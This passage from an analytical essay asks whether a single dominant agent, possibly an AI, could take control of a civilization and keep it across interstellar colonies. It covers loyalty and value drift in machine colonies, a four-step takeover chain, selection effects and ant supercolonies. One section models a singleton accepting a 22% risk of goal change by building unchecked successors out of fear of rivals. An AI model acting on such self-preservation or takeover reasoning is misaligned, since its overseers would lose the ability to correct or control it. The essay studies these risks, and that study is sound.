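But copies with identical goals can still come into conflict. Two copies that both want the galaxy filled with telescopes have no reason to fight, but two that each want to rule it are enemies from the start. The goals would also have to be detailed enough to direct the copies' behaviour. Copies in different places will learn different things and may work against each other for a while. It makes sense to call them one agent if sharing what they have learned is enough to end the disagreement when they meet, but not if they have to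 bargain.

Bostrom's note doesn't settle whether identical copies that can never meet are one agent or several. It allows for many separate singletons, which suggests several, but its passage on shared values suggests one. The answer matters little, because a colony beyond Olson's horizon cannot send a signal home, let alone a fleet.

### Banning departure

Colonies within reach are a more serious problem. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that a strong world government that values its rules would ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable distance. He imagines a government a few centuries from now that limits population growth, economic competition and changes in values. An independent colony could drop all of those limits, and its descendants might outcompete the people who kept them. Including colonies as equals in decisions would slow everything down, and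 it would be hard to make them wait for permission from home.

The ban would have to work every time, because a single lasting failure could undo all the successes. Suppose one expedition escapes, and its descendants spread ten light years further every 500 years. After 10,000 years they could occupy the more than 100,000 stars within 200 light years, while the government at home would still have one. Even if they never came back, the government would have stopped being a singleton as soon as it could no longer stop them.

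It would also be hard to catch the expedition. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) notes that mutated probes that preyed on normal ones would struggle to catch any with the same top speed. Even if a pursuer knew where the colonists had gone, leaving ten years after them at the same speed would give them a decade to prepare before it arrived.

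How easily a government could prevent the launch depends on the size of the ship. At a tenth of the speed of light, a 1,000-tonne ship has kinetic energy equal to about three-quarters of the energy humanity uses in a year, which would be hard to gather in secret. A one-kilogram probe at the same speed needs only as much energy as a large power station generates in five days. If a probe that small could build a colony on arrival, the government would have to watch almost every powerful machine in the solar system.

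One reader of Hanson's essay asked what tyranny could reduce escapes to zero forever, when thousands of people a year got out of North Korea. Tighter borders have since cut arrivals in South Korea from about 2,900 in 2009 to 236 in 2024, but not to zero. Another reader, commenting on *Our Likely Future Filter*, pointed out that the ban would have to last for the half billion years in which Earth can still support advanced life. To have a 90% chance of that, a government would have to keep the yearly risk of escape to about one in five billion.

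There may be few people to stop from leaving for another star. Someone in the same discussion doubts that anyone would pay for such a slow, dangerous trip, given that people haven't colonized the deep ocean. An Econlib article on alien visitors argues that a centrally run society could not develop interstellar travel. That seems too strong, since the Soviet Union's central planners put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. The argument applies even less to a machine that could plan an economy better than Soviet officials did.

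### Sending only loyal machines

A government might be able to send machines that share its goals, instead of either banning colonies or letting them be independent. The machines would also occupy the nearby stars before any runaway could reach them. Hanson considers a similar idea, expeditions that Earth's government constrains permanently, and calls it "crazy hard". His objections about slow decisions and unequal colonists apply mainly to people, who have opinions of their own, while the difficulty with machines is making them reliable.

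Suppose machines settle 100 billion stars in hops of ten light years, and each new colony has an independent chance p of turning disloyal when it is founded. Then

P(no failure in n foundings) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The far edge of the galaxy is about 75,000 light years from the sun, so the most distant colonies would be at the end of a chain of 7,500 copies.

| Chance of failure per founding | Chance that a chain of 7,500 stays loyal | Expected failures in 100 billion foundings | Chance of no failure anywhere |
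|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 10 million | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.3% | 100,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in a billion | over 99.99% | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in a trillion | over 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A designer who looked only at single chains would accept a failure rate of one in a million, but the whole project needs a rate closer to one in a trillion. If every colony also rebuilt its machines once every thousand years for a million years, there would be a thousand times as many chances to fail, and the acceptable rate would fall to one in a quadrillion.

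Even that is achievable for random damage to stored data, as the example of the 11 copies shows. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) uses similar reasoning against the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who feared that self-copying probes would mutate and consume the galaxy. A simple checksum, a number computed from the data that changes if the data change, might be enough to stop a mutated probe from starting up. Computer memory already corrects its own errors so well that very few get through.

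Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-copying probes whose parts have limited accuracy will accumulate errors until they break down, even if their design is optimal. Each civilization would then have only a small sphere of working probes around it. This would limit how far a singleton could spread but would not give it a rival, because broken probes would not compete with it.

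A checksum can't detect a machine whose stored goals are intact but which interprets them differently, either because it faces a situation nobody foresaw or because an intruder has persuaded it to. If 11 copies reason in the same way, the same argument may fool all of them, and a vote among them won't help. Competition could also change which machines have the most influence, even if each one stays as it was built. Colonies that devoted a little less effort to obeying instructions and a little more to founding new colonies would become the most numerous. Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks AI values could be small, modular, redundantly stored and insulated from the rest of the system, but would still drift because of influence and competition.

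Yudkowsky proposes that an AI prevent drift by proving mathematically that each change it makes to itself is correct. In a passage Tomasik also quotes, Yudkowsky argues that an AI which makes a billion unproven changes is bound to go wrong, because every change carries its own risk, while one that proved its changes correct would at least have a chance. By the formula above, even a one-in-a-billion risk per change leaves only a 37% chance that all billion succeed. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are possible for AI systems that learn in ways nobody can interpret, which he considers the most plausible kind.

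The system doesn't have to be perfect if loyal colonies can suppress a disloyal neighbour. With one failure per billion foundings, there would be about 100 rebellions, and if the neighbours stopped 99.9% of them, the chance that none succeeded would again be 90%. Suppression might work deep inside settled territory, where loyal colonies surround the rebel. At the frontier, a rebel colony has empty stars on one side and can keep moving outward as fast as its pursuers. The frontier is also where machines meet the most unfamiliar conditions and wait longest for advice, so failures are probably more common there.

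### Fear of alien competitors

A singleton with perfectly loyal colonies could still meet aliens it had not helped shape. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, simulated civilizations that arise at random places and times in the galaxy, and grouped them by whether an earlier one's signals could reach a later one before the later one emerged. One ancient, long-lived civilization was not enough to bring them all into a single group. With 500 civilizations, a single group formed only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average, and it formed more easily when they all appeared within a short period.

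In *Self-improvement races*, Oesterheld (2016) compares competing AIs to countries in an arms race, because each AI may sacrifice safety to improve faster. Tomasik reports Oesterheld's suggestion that fear of aliens could put a singleton under the same pressure to build successors it can't check.

Let a be the chance that the singleton loses to aliens if it stays as it is, b the smaller chance if it builds a successor, and g the chance that the successor has different goals. If the singleton cares only about whether its own goals win, it should build the successor when

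(1 − g)(1 − b) > 1 − a

If a successor would cut the chance of defeat from 30% to 10%, the singleton should accept up to a 22% chance of losing its goals. An agent might take that risk to survive even if it would never take it for extra comfort.

The pressure is weaker if there is plenty of time. Hanson expects that in roughly a billion years humanity's descendants will meet civilizations that spread quickly and visibly through space. Spending a thousand years checking each new design would then matter very little. The pressure would also disappear if technology had a limit and the singleton had reached it. But a singleton can't be sure how close its neighbours are, and it could fear them even with little evidence. The economist Wim Naudé already recommends developing AI faster as a precaution, partly because of the "dark forest" hypothesis that civilizations may destroy any others they find.

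Many accounts of AI risk assume that an AI would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that a much more capable successor would endanger the original AI in the same way that superhuman AI endangers people, so an AI that understood this would refrain from improving itself. This argument is persuasive for an AI with no rivals, but less so for one that expects to be destroyed if it does not improve.

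Upgrading is also riskier for a singleton that has spread out. In one solar system, it could test a successor, replace every machine within days and remain a single agent, even if its goals had changed. A singleton spread over a thousand light years would need centuries to do the same, and a colony that believed aliens were close might not wait for an approved design. If colonies hurriedly built their own successors, each of which might have different goals, the singleton might become several agents before news of one upgrade reached the other colonies.

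## Which parts of the argument apply to any technological species

No ruler can send an order faster than light, so distance would weaken an alien government's control over its colonies just as much as a human one's. Other parts of the argument depend on facts about Earth that might have been different on another planet. Humans split their planet into about two hundred states, several of those states built nuclear weapons long before anyone built capable AI, and the leading AI companies are only months apart.

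The table sorts the main causes behind the four steps to a takeover by where they come from.

| Step | Physics and economics | The planet | Biology and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, concentrated transition | Cheap copying of software; returns to research; time to train and test | Location of energy, metals and chip factories | How freely researchers share ideas |
| Lead that lasts | Copying costs less than inventing | Number of rivals and their isolation | Secrecy, trade and migration |
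| Control gained from the lead | Energy in atomic nuclei | Uranium ore; gravity; places to hide weapons | Willingness to attack or to surrender |
| Control kept | Signal delay; error correction | Distance to other places to live | Lifespan, loyalty, drift in values |

The speed of the transition probably varies least between species. Any species that builds computers can easily copy programs, so it can run a million copies of one machine researcher as soon as it has the hardware. The value of r, which determines whether software progress accelerates or fades, could vary more. On Earth, r differs between kinds of software, so its value for another species may depend on which kind of AI that species happens to develop first.

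How concentrated the transition is depends more on history. Forethought thinks present evidence cannot rule out an intelligence explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. But on Earth, the leading project would still depend on outsiders such as ASML. A species whose chip industry had developed in one country would have a more concentrated transition under the same laws of physics.

### Landmasses and the number of rivals

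Geography matters most for whether a lead lasts, because it affects how many rivals there are. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) models how states form on a detailed map of Eurasia's terrain and farmland. In the model, terrain alone produced many states in Europe and a single one in China. But terrain wasn't necessary, because the model gave the same result when the only difference was northern China's large area of very productive land.

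The model reproduces an outcome its builders already knew, so it can show that geography alone could have produced that outcome, but not that it did. If it did, some planets would have one dominant state before anyone there built a computer, and others would have dozens of states.

The table gives the average lead of the first rival over the second, W/(n + 1), for different numbers of rivals (n) and arrival windows (W).

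| Rivals | Two-year window | Ten-year window | Fifty-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 3.3 years | 17 years |
| 4 | 5 months | 2 years | 10 years |
| 9 | 2.4 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 19 | 1.2 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |

Reducing the number of rivals from nineteen to two makes the lead nearly seven times as long, while widening the window from two years to fifty makes it 25 times as long, and the window has no obvious upper limit. Mesopotamia had states by about 3200 BC, and Mexico had them about three thousand years later, because oceans kept the two regions from learning from each other. The window for AI might be thousands of years on a planet whose continents had no contact until one of them had computers, but it shrinks to months among rivals that trade, publish and spy on one another.

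The number of landmasses may matter less than how early their inhabitants first meet. Two continents in contact since antiquity would probably develop AI within a few years of each other, even if their governments were very different.

### Uranium, gravity and access to space

Nuclear retaliation might not protect a leader's rivals on every planet. Atomic nuclei contain the same energy everywhere, but building a bomb would be much harder on some planets. About 0.7% of natural uranium on Earth is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and it decays faster than the rest. In two billion years its share will be about 0.14%, too little to run a reactor without enriching the fuel. A species on a planet with uranium that old might reach advanced AI before any of its states had nuclear weapons. The leader would then face one less obstacle, unless its rivals could threaten it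 with something else, such as an engineered disease.

Gravity affects several steps at once. As Hippke (2018), in *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult*, explains, the fuel a rocket needs grows exponentially with the surface gravity of the planet it leaves. The underlying formula is

launch mass / final mass = e^(v/u)

where v is the speed the rocket has to reach and u is the speed of its exhaust. Escaping from Earth takes 11.2 km per second. If the exhaust leaves at 3.4 km per second, which is typical of chemical rockets, every tonne that escapes needs 27 tonnes on the launch pad, ignoring air resistance and the weight of empty stages. *A Tether-Assisted Space Launch System for Super-Earths* (2018) gives an escape speed of 27.1 km per second for the densest super-Earths, the planets between Earth and Neptune in size. At that speed, each tonne needs about 2,900 tonnes at launch.

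Hippke concludes that chemical rockets can escape from planets of up to ten times the Earth's mass, but that leaving heavier planets would require something like nuclear propulsion. The tether paper proposes catching the rocket with a long cable that swings it up to speed. This would cut the speed the rocket must supply by 40%, and the launch mass in the example to about 120 tonnes. But someone would first have to put the cable in place, and could then launch far more cheaply than anyone else.

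High gravity would both help and hinder a would-be ruler. Rebels could not easily leave the planet, so an established ruler could more easily stay in power. Rivals would also find it harder to retaliate, because long-range missiles need nearly the speed of an orbiting satellite. On the other hand, the ruler could not cheaply put interceptors or solar collectors in orbit. Hippke mentions that erosion on a heavy planet could leave flat land and shallow seas full of islands. This might give the planet many separate peoples, which could make it harder for one ruler to emerge.

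### Where biology matters

Biology and culture probably matter most in the middle steps of the argument. Eisenhower rejected a preventive war largely because of how many people it would kill. A species that cared less about strangers, or was less afraid of losing, might have attacked as soon as one of its states had enough bombs. In a species that was bad at keeping secrets, a lead would disappear faster. Species that live in colonies might differ from humans in both their willingness to attack and their ability to keep secrets.

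Biology matters less once machines are in charge, because copying and error correction work the same way whoever invented them. Aliens might therefore differ a good deal from humans in how easily one agent takes control, but much less in how long that agent keeps it, if the agent is a machine whose makers gave it stable goals.

### Putting numbers into the chain

If each of the four steps has a 40% chance for humans, given that the earlier steps have happened, the chance that a leader takes over is about 3%. It rises to 41% if each step has an 80% chance. These figures and those in the next table are illustrations, not estimates. The table starts from the 40% figures and changes only those that would plausibly differ on another planet.

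| Case | Fast, concentrated transition | Lead lasts | Lead becomes control | Control kept | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.6% |
| Two rivals, long isolated | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.7% |
| Twenty rivals that trade and spy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| Old planet with poor uranium | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.8% |
| Heavy planet that is hard to leave | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.8% |

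The first factor, the chance that a transition is fast and concentrated, stays the same because it depends mostly on physics and economics, although the location of chip factories could change it somewhat. If only 40% of transitions are fast and concentrated, a leader can take over in at most 40% of cases, however favourable the planet is.

The table combines two kinds of uncertainty. The number of rivals varies from planet to planet, but whether software can improve itself explosively probably has the same answer everywhere, and people don't know it yet. Suppose the 0.4 means a 40% chance that such explosions are possible at all. Then either they are possible for every species, and a leader takes over on 6.4% of planets like Earth, or they are impossible and no leader ever does. The average across these two cases is still 2.6%, but that isn't the actual chance for any species.

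This affects what humans could learn about aliens from their own future. If an intelligence explosion happens on Earth, that would be strong evidence that other species can have one too. If an American company's lead then disappears because a Chinese company downloads its methods, that would be much weaker evidence about what would happen on a planet with two isolated continents.

A singleton can also form without a takeover by a leader. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, if no takeover happens, polities eventually merge or agree on a common authority. The total for humans is then 2.6% + 97.4% × 30%, or about 32%. For the planet with two isolated rivals it is 35%, so tripling the chance of takeover hardly changes the total. But geography also affects mergers. If having only two powers raised the chance of a later merger or agreement to 60%, the total for that planet would be 63%. In these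 examples, mergers and agreements account for most of the difference between the planets.

### Whether the founders of space-faring civilizations are alike

The argument so far has treated alien planets as widely varied. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025), an EA Forum post, Maxime Riché argues that the aliens who matter most will vary less than people assume. He focuses on the "shapers" of a civilization that spreads through space, defined as the smallest group whose characteristics would give 80% of the predictive power of knowing the whole civilization. He suggests that on Earth these might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the ten thousand most influential if power stays dispersed.

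He describes these people as the winners of seven races, each of which rules out many possible founders.

| Competitors | Likely winners |
|---|---|
| Forms of life | Life based on carbon and water |
| Planets | Planets that stay habitable for billions of years, with some instability |
| Species on a planet | Land-based predators with large brains that learn well from one another |
| Regions | Populous regions with energy, coasts and navigable rivers |
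| Countries | Countries under early pressure to favour science and economic freedom |
| Companies | Large companies that sell digital products |
| Individuals | People with the most influence over the first superintelligent machines |

The winner of each race eventually prevents the others from finishing. The first intelligent species, for example, takes over the most productive parts of its planet and leaves no room for another to evolve. Riché also expects some habits to arise independently in many places, because scarcity and specialization exist everywhere. Any species that delegates work has to deal with agents who know more than their employers, so it should come to value honesty and accountability. He assumes that species reach the stars by building AI. He thinks natural evolution is too slow to produce comparable minds in time and biological enhancement is too limited, though he grants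 that he may be partly wrong about enhancement. If he is right, every space-faring species goes through the transition that the four-step chain describes.

If each of the seven races removed a quarter of the possibilities, 13% would remain, but if each removed three-quarters, only one in 16,000 would. Riché gives both fractions as examples of what a milder race might do, and says the post isn't meant to estimate how strong the races are. Some of the races are also historically doubtful. He treats early power as a good predictor of later power, but many of the great conquerors came from the edges of older and richer regions. He also links economic success to political freedom, but Chinese companies' AI now trails the best American AI by only a few months.

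Riché uses the mediocrity principle to infer similar futures from similar founders. Under this principle, people should assume they are typical until they have information that sets them apart. He argues that if nothing distinguishes humanity's future civilization from alien ones, we should expect all of them to produce about equally valuable futures. He thinks we know so little about how a founder's traits affect the distant future that we should conclude otherwise only if humanity is very unusual. He says his post leaves out the arguments against its claim.

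His claim is about values and doesn't directly address how many agents end up in charge. Founders could be alike everywhere and still number ten on one planet and ten thousand on another, since he considers both possible on Earth. At most, the mediocrity principle supports using the estimated chance of a human singleton as a first guess for aliens, and that guess would be no more reliable than the human estimate.

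The obvious objection is that humanity is the only civilization anyone has observed. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to Riché's series, quotes Anthony DiGiovanni making this point about whether humans would use space better than aliens. The problem is worse for predicting how many agents a transition will leave, because humanity's own transition isn't finished, so we don't have even one result to generalize from.

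A single result from Earth would be weak evidence about other civilizations. Suppose we start by treating every possible share of civilizations that produce a singleton, from none to all, as equally likely. If Earth then produced one, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next civilization a two-in-three chance of doing the same. But the 90% range for the true share would still run from 22% to 97%.

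### Which civilizations expand

Riché gives more weight to aliens whose descendants will occupy more of space. This can change the answer, because the civilizations that spread may not resemble those that arise. Suppose 60% of civilizations become unified under a singleton and the other 40% stay divided. If 20% of the unified ones expand to other stars and 80% of the divided ones do, then

unified share of expanding civilizations = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%

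Most civilizations would have a single ruler, but an explorer who met only the expanding ones would conclude that this was fairly rare. The result depends on the ratio of the two expansion rates, not their size, so rates of 0.2% and 0.8% would give the same result.

Hanson suggests that a world government might keep its species from spreading by forbidding colonists to leave. In *Our Likely Future Filter* he calls this the biggest remaining obstacle to a species like ours becoming a civilization visible from far away. He thinks each species faces this obstacle only once, and either overcomes it or fails within a short time by cosmic standards.

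A unified civilization that only delays expansion would lose very little territory. If an expanding civilization has about a billion years before it meets another, leaving a million years late reduces the distance it covers by 0.1% and the volume by 0.3%. So selection works against governments that never let anyone leave, but hardly at all against those that take a long time to decide.

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) distinguishes selection between civilizations from selection within them. In a civilization where many groups compete, those that most want to expand end up with the most territory, and their values spread with them. If someone locks in a civilization's values early, selection within it stops, and only selection between civilizations remains. Buhler thinks selection within civilizations would be much stronger, which suggests that divided civilizations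 would become more eager to expand over time, while a singleton with fixed goals would not.

Buhler also gives the best reason to doubt that the difference is large. Territory is useful for almost any goal, so agents that don't value expansion for its own sake might still colonize first, to avoid falling behind, and pursue their real aims later. He cites Carl Shulman's argument that agents who want as many happy lives as possible would be nearly as eager to expand as agents who want only to expand. If 60% of unified civilizations expanded instead of 20%, they would make up 53% of all expanding civilizations.

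One commenter on Buhler's post expects selection between civilizations to be extremely weak, and selection within them to be fairly weak. He observes that the people competing to control advanced AI on Earth seem more acquisitive than average, but not drastically so. Earth is again a single example, but it counts slightly against the idea that competition quickly selects the most expansionist agents.

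### Which civilizations survive

Selection could also favour unity, because a civilization has to survive long enough to expand. In *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, Oesterheld distinguishes dangers by which kinds of civilization survive them. If most civilizations die in wars with weapons of mass destruction, the survivors will tend to be peaceful, perhaps because they have a world government or an authoritarian one. If the danger is a problem that everybody must solve together, such as a badly damaged climate, the survivors will be good at coordination. Asteroids don't favour any particular kind of civilization. Oesterheld calls all of this speculative, and his list of traits that might prevent war also includes democracy, capitalism and nuclear deterrence, which divided worlds can have too.

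AI doesn't fit easily among these dangers. A civilization that loses control of its machines may be gone, but the machines could colonize space themselves, so there would still be an expanding civilization. Oesterheld expects species that race to build AI to have more trouble controlling it, and so to have less influence. But this changes who expands, and the escaped machines could be one agent or many.

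Suppose 90% of unified civilizations survive and only 30% of divided ones do, with the same expansion rates as before. Out of every thousand civilizations, 540 unified and 120 divided ones survive, and 108 unified and 96 divided ones expand. The unified share rises from 27% to 53%. In general,

odds that an expanding civilization is unified = (starting odds) × (ratio of survival rates) × (ratio of expansion rates)

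where each ratio puts the unified rate first. Here that is 1.5 × 3 × 0.25, or 1.125. If unified civilizations are four times less likely to expand, they must be four times more likely to survive for the two effects to cancel.

Unified civilizations might even be less likely to survive than divided ones. In *Group Organisms and Fermi Paradox* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares a fully merged civilization to a species with only one member in one small habitat. Even without war, it could die from a flaw that copies itself, a bad bet on next year's harvest or suicide. A reader replied that a centralized society could coordinate easily, keep reserves and guard against such accidents. Schwitzgebel answered that it would still need to avoid a single fatal misjudgment, and that nothing would have selected it for good judgment. If 30% of unified civilizations and 50% of divided ones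 survived, the unified share of expanding civilizations would be only 18%.

His argument requires the parts to be so interdependent that they can't survive the collapse of the whole. A world government with separate farms, cities and power stations would not be that fragile. The danger also shrinks once a civilization has spread to several stars, so a government that bans departure stays exposed for as long as the ban lasts.

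| Survival rates (unified, divided) | Expansion rates (unified, divided) | Unified share of expanding civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20%, 80% | 27% |
| Equal | 60%, 80% | 53% |
| 90%, 30% | 20%, 80% | 53% |
| 90%, 30% | 60%, 80% | 77% |
| 30%, 50% | 20%, 80% | 18% |

All five rows start from the same 60%. Nobody knows any of these rates, so selection effects widen the range of reasonable answers without clearly moving it up or down. The shares also describe civilizations at the time they leave home, and one that leaves under a single ruler may later split.

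### What the empty sky can tell

If restrictive governments kept most civilizations at home, that might explain why astronomers see no aliens. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) allows a rough check of this idea. It models "grabby" civilizations, which spread quickly through space, all at the same speed. They visibly change the regions they occupy and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. In the model, only one in R quieter civilizations gives rise to a grabby one, within about ten million years.

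The model doesn't count the agents in a civilization, but the argument behind it for steady expansion relies on civilizations being divided. On this argument, competition favours colonizers whatever most individuals want, and coordination over such distances is hard, so if one group stops expanding, the spread usually continues elsewhere. Even if only a tiny share of civilizations behave this way, as may be the case, those few could still have most of the effect on the universe.

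Unity affects their model through R, the number of civilizations for each one that expands. If 60% of civilizations are unified, and 20% of those expand compared with 80% of the rest, then 44% of all civilizations expand and R is about 2.3. That is close to 2.5, the median answer in a Twitter poll that one of the authors ran about humanity's own chances. But with the model's middle settings, R would have to exceed ten thousand before we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy. If civilizations last a million years, R would have to exceed ten million before we should expect one there now.

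Suppose that unified civilizations never expand and 80% of divided ones do. For R to exceed ten thousand, fewer than one civilization in eight thousand could stay divided. Anyone who thinks our galaxy has had other civilizations, and that governments kept them at home, must believe that almost every species unifies and that its government almost never fails. The requirement is weaker if most divided civilizations destroy themselves before expanding, but then governments explain less of the silence.

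The model also explains why we see no alien civilizations, without assuming any governments. If expanding civilizations move at a large fraction of the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so there are few places from which anyone could see them before they arrive. If they had been near enough for us to see, they would probably have occupied our region before humans evolved.

This reasoning assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes that, arguing that machines could spread without harvesting energy on a galactic scale. The lack of obvious alien empires would then show that conspicuous ones are rare, but would not rule out quiet ones. Astronomers could not infer that aliens stayed at home, let alone that a single ruler kept them there.

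## Would eusocial or collective aliens unify more readily?

A worker ant spends her life raising another ant's offspring and will die to defend them. If a species that lived this way built a civilization, its rulers would have little to fear from coups, its soldiers would not desert, and its officials would have no reason to sell secrets to a rival. Because the members of each colony would already serve a common purpose, the species would have fewer conflicting interests to reconcile than humans do, and it might be more likely to end up under a single dominant agent.

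Few people have seriously defended the idea that eusocial or collective aliens would unify more readily. Hive minds are common in science fiction, and some readers argue online that sterile workers can pass on their genes only by helping their queen, so they would no more evolve a desire for independence than liver cells did. A blog post, *The Eusocial Expansion Hypothesis*, discusses colony-living aliens at length, but focuses on how they would spread through space. It argues that such a species would keep producing surplus queens, and that a single fertilized queen could found a new civilization around another star. Each new colony would be autonomous, so this process would multiply independent agents rather than unite them. *Xenology*, a book about alien life, considers solitary animals instead, and expects aliens descended from cat-like hunters to carry their individualism into politics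 and war.

### Why workers serve a queen

A species is eusocial if it lives in colonies where generations overlap, members share the care of the young, and a few reproduce while the rest work for them. Ants, termites, honeybees and naked mole-rats are eusocial. Sterile workers puzzled Darwin, because natural selection favours traits that help their owners leave descendants, and these workers leave none.

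In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that a worker spreads her genes by helping relatives who carry copies of them. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and r is their relatedness, roughly the share of genes they have in common through recent descent. Suppose a worker gives up three offspring to help.

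| Recipient | r | Extra offspring the recipient must gain |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | More than 3 |
| Full sister in an ant colony | 3/4 | More than 4 |
| Full sibling in most animals | 1/2 | More than 6 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | More than 24 |
| Unrelated | 0 | No gain is enough |

Ant sisters are unusually closely related because of haplodiploidy, the way ants inherit their genes. A male ant develops from an unfertilized egg, so he has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters share all the genes they got from their father and, on average, half of those they got from their mother, so their relatedness, r, is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4. A worker shares only half her genes with a daughter.

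Hamilton suggested that this explained why so many eusocial species are ants, bees and wasps, but the explanation has not held up well. A worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, so if the colony raises equal numbers of both sexes, her average relatedness to her siblings is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. If her mother mated with ten males who fathered equal shares of the daughters, her average relatedness to her sisters falls to 0.3. Termites, naked mole-rats and some shrimps are eusocial without this kind of inheritance.

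Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*, went further and argued that relatedness is a consequence of eusociality rather than its cause. The roughly 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and their close relatives are all haplodiploid, yet none is eusocial. Nowak and his co-authors also argued that Hamilton's method works only under restrictive assumptions, such as that the effects of different helpers add up, and that when these assumptions hold it gives the same answer as ordinary natural selection. They think the decisive step toward eusociality was building a nest that was worth defending and close to food.

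Wilson had already moved toward this view. The Harvard Gazette's *How ant (and human) societies might grow* reports that in 2005 he and Bert Hölldobler pointed to a carpenter bee whose subordinates usually stay with a queen if they are unrelated to her and leave if they are related.

Most specialists were not persuaded. In 2011, 137 biologists signed a reply in *Nature* defending Hamilton's approach, partly because it had correctly predicted results such as the ratio of males to females that colonies raise. There is also evidence that eusocial insects evolved from ancestors whose queens mated with only one male, as expected if close kinship mattered at the start.

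Kinship or a shared nest may hold a colony together, but neither gives much reason to expect a united planet. The effect of kinship weakens outside the family, and members who share a nest cooperate because they have something to defend against outsiders.

### War between colonies

The main objection to the proposal is that unity within colonies does not bring unity between them. Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare* describes marauder ants in Malaysia that advance in tens of thousands and do not retreat, even when death is certain. Several small workers pin down an enemy until a larger one arrives and cuts it apart.

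Closer kinship within a colony can even accompany more hostility toward other colonies. Fire ant colonies have either one queen or several. According to *The Organization of Foraging in the Fire Ant, Solenopsis invicta*, workers from different single-queen colonies often fight when they meet, and each colony defends a territory. Workers in multi-queen colonies are less closely related to their nestmates, yet they don't fight workers from other multi-queen colonies or defend territories against them. Colonies do occasionally merge. Nowak and colleagues mention termites whose unrelated colonies fuse, but only after repeated fighting that leaves a single royal pair.

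The Argentine ant comes closest to large-scale unity. In its native range, a colony is usually no more than a few hundred metres across. Ships and trains have carried the ants to other continents, where they have few serious competitors and some colonies have become enormous. Moffett (2012), in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, reports that one of them spans 6,000 km in Europe, 2,800 km in Australia and 1,000 km in California, where it may have a trillion members. An ant carried from one of these regions to another joins the local workforce after a brief inspection at most.

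Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, tested how far this tolerance extends. They collected ants belonging to two supercolonies from 33 places along the coasts of southern Europe, and put pairs of workers from different places together for ten minutes. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, even if they came from opposite ends of its range. When the workers came from different supercolonies, a worker died in 235 of 241 trials. The researchers then kept the ants in the laboratory for 18 months, by which time all the workers had hatched there and lived under the same conditions, and repeated the tests. Workers from different supercolonies still killed one another.

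In the wild, this hostility produces permanent front lines. Thomas, Payne-Makris and colleagues (2006), in *When supercolonies collide*, found 16 places in California where supercolonies met at abrupt borders. They visited nine of these weekly for six months and saw intense fighting throughout. Live Science's *Genocide Rules Ant Warfare* estimates that at least 15 million ants died along one colony's border in six months. An essay quoted in *ant geopolitics*, an online discussion, adds that the front was a few centimetres wide and several kilometres long, and that neither side made lasting gains.

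### Kinship and recognition cues

Close kinship does not explain the peace inside a supercolony. A supercolony contains so many queens that two workers from the same nest are usually no more closely related than two from distant nests. *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) combined data from five populations and estimated the relatedness of nestmates at 0.009, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

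But relatedness depends on whom one compares the ants with. In a more general form, it is

r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄)

where Q is the average genetic similarity of two individuals that interact, and Q̄ is the average similarity in the population in which they compete. If Q is 0.8 and Q̄ is 0.6, then r is 0.5. If Q̄ rises to 0.8, r falls to zero, although the two individuals are as similar as before.

Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range*, measured relatedness among 11 supercolonies along three kilometres of road in Argentina. Nestmates had an average relatedness of 0.02 when compared with the rest of their own supercolony, and 0.30 when compared with the ants of all 11. So a worker that helps her colony still helps genes like her own compete with those of neighbouring colonies. If one supercolony covered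 the planet, it would have no neighbours, and relatedness between nestmates would be close to zero however peaceful the ants were.

Competition may also keep supercolonies cooperative. Selfish mutants, such as larvae that become queens when the colony needs workers, should spread within a colony and eventually weaken it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that healthier rivals then eliminate the weakened colonies. Turnover is high where the ants are native. Only one of the 12 supercolonies that lived along the road in 1999 was still there in 2005, so about a third disappeared each year. A supercolony without rivals would lose this check, just as Turchin and Gavrilets expect a world state without an outside enemy to split. ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution* reports that only 15 to 20 of more than 12,000 known ant species form supercolonies and that evolution should eventually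 end them. But that would take many generations, and a species with advanced machines might put one agent permanently in charge sooner.

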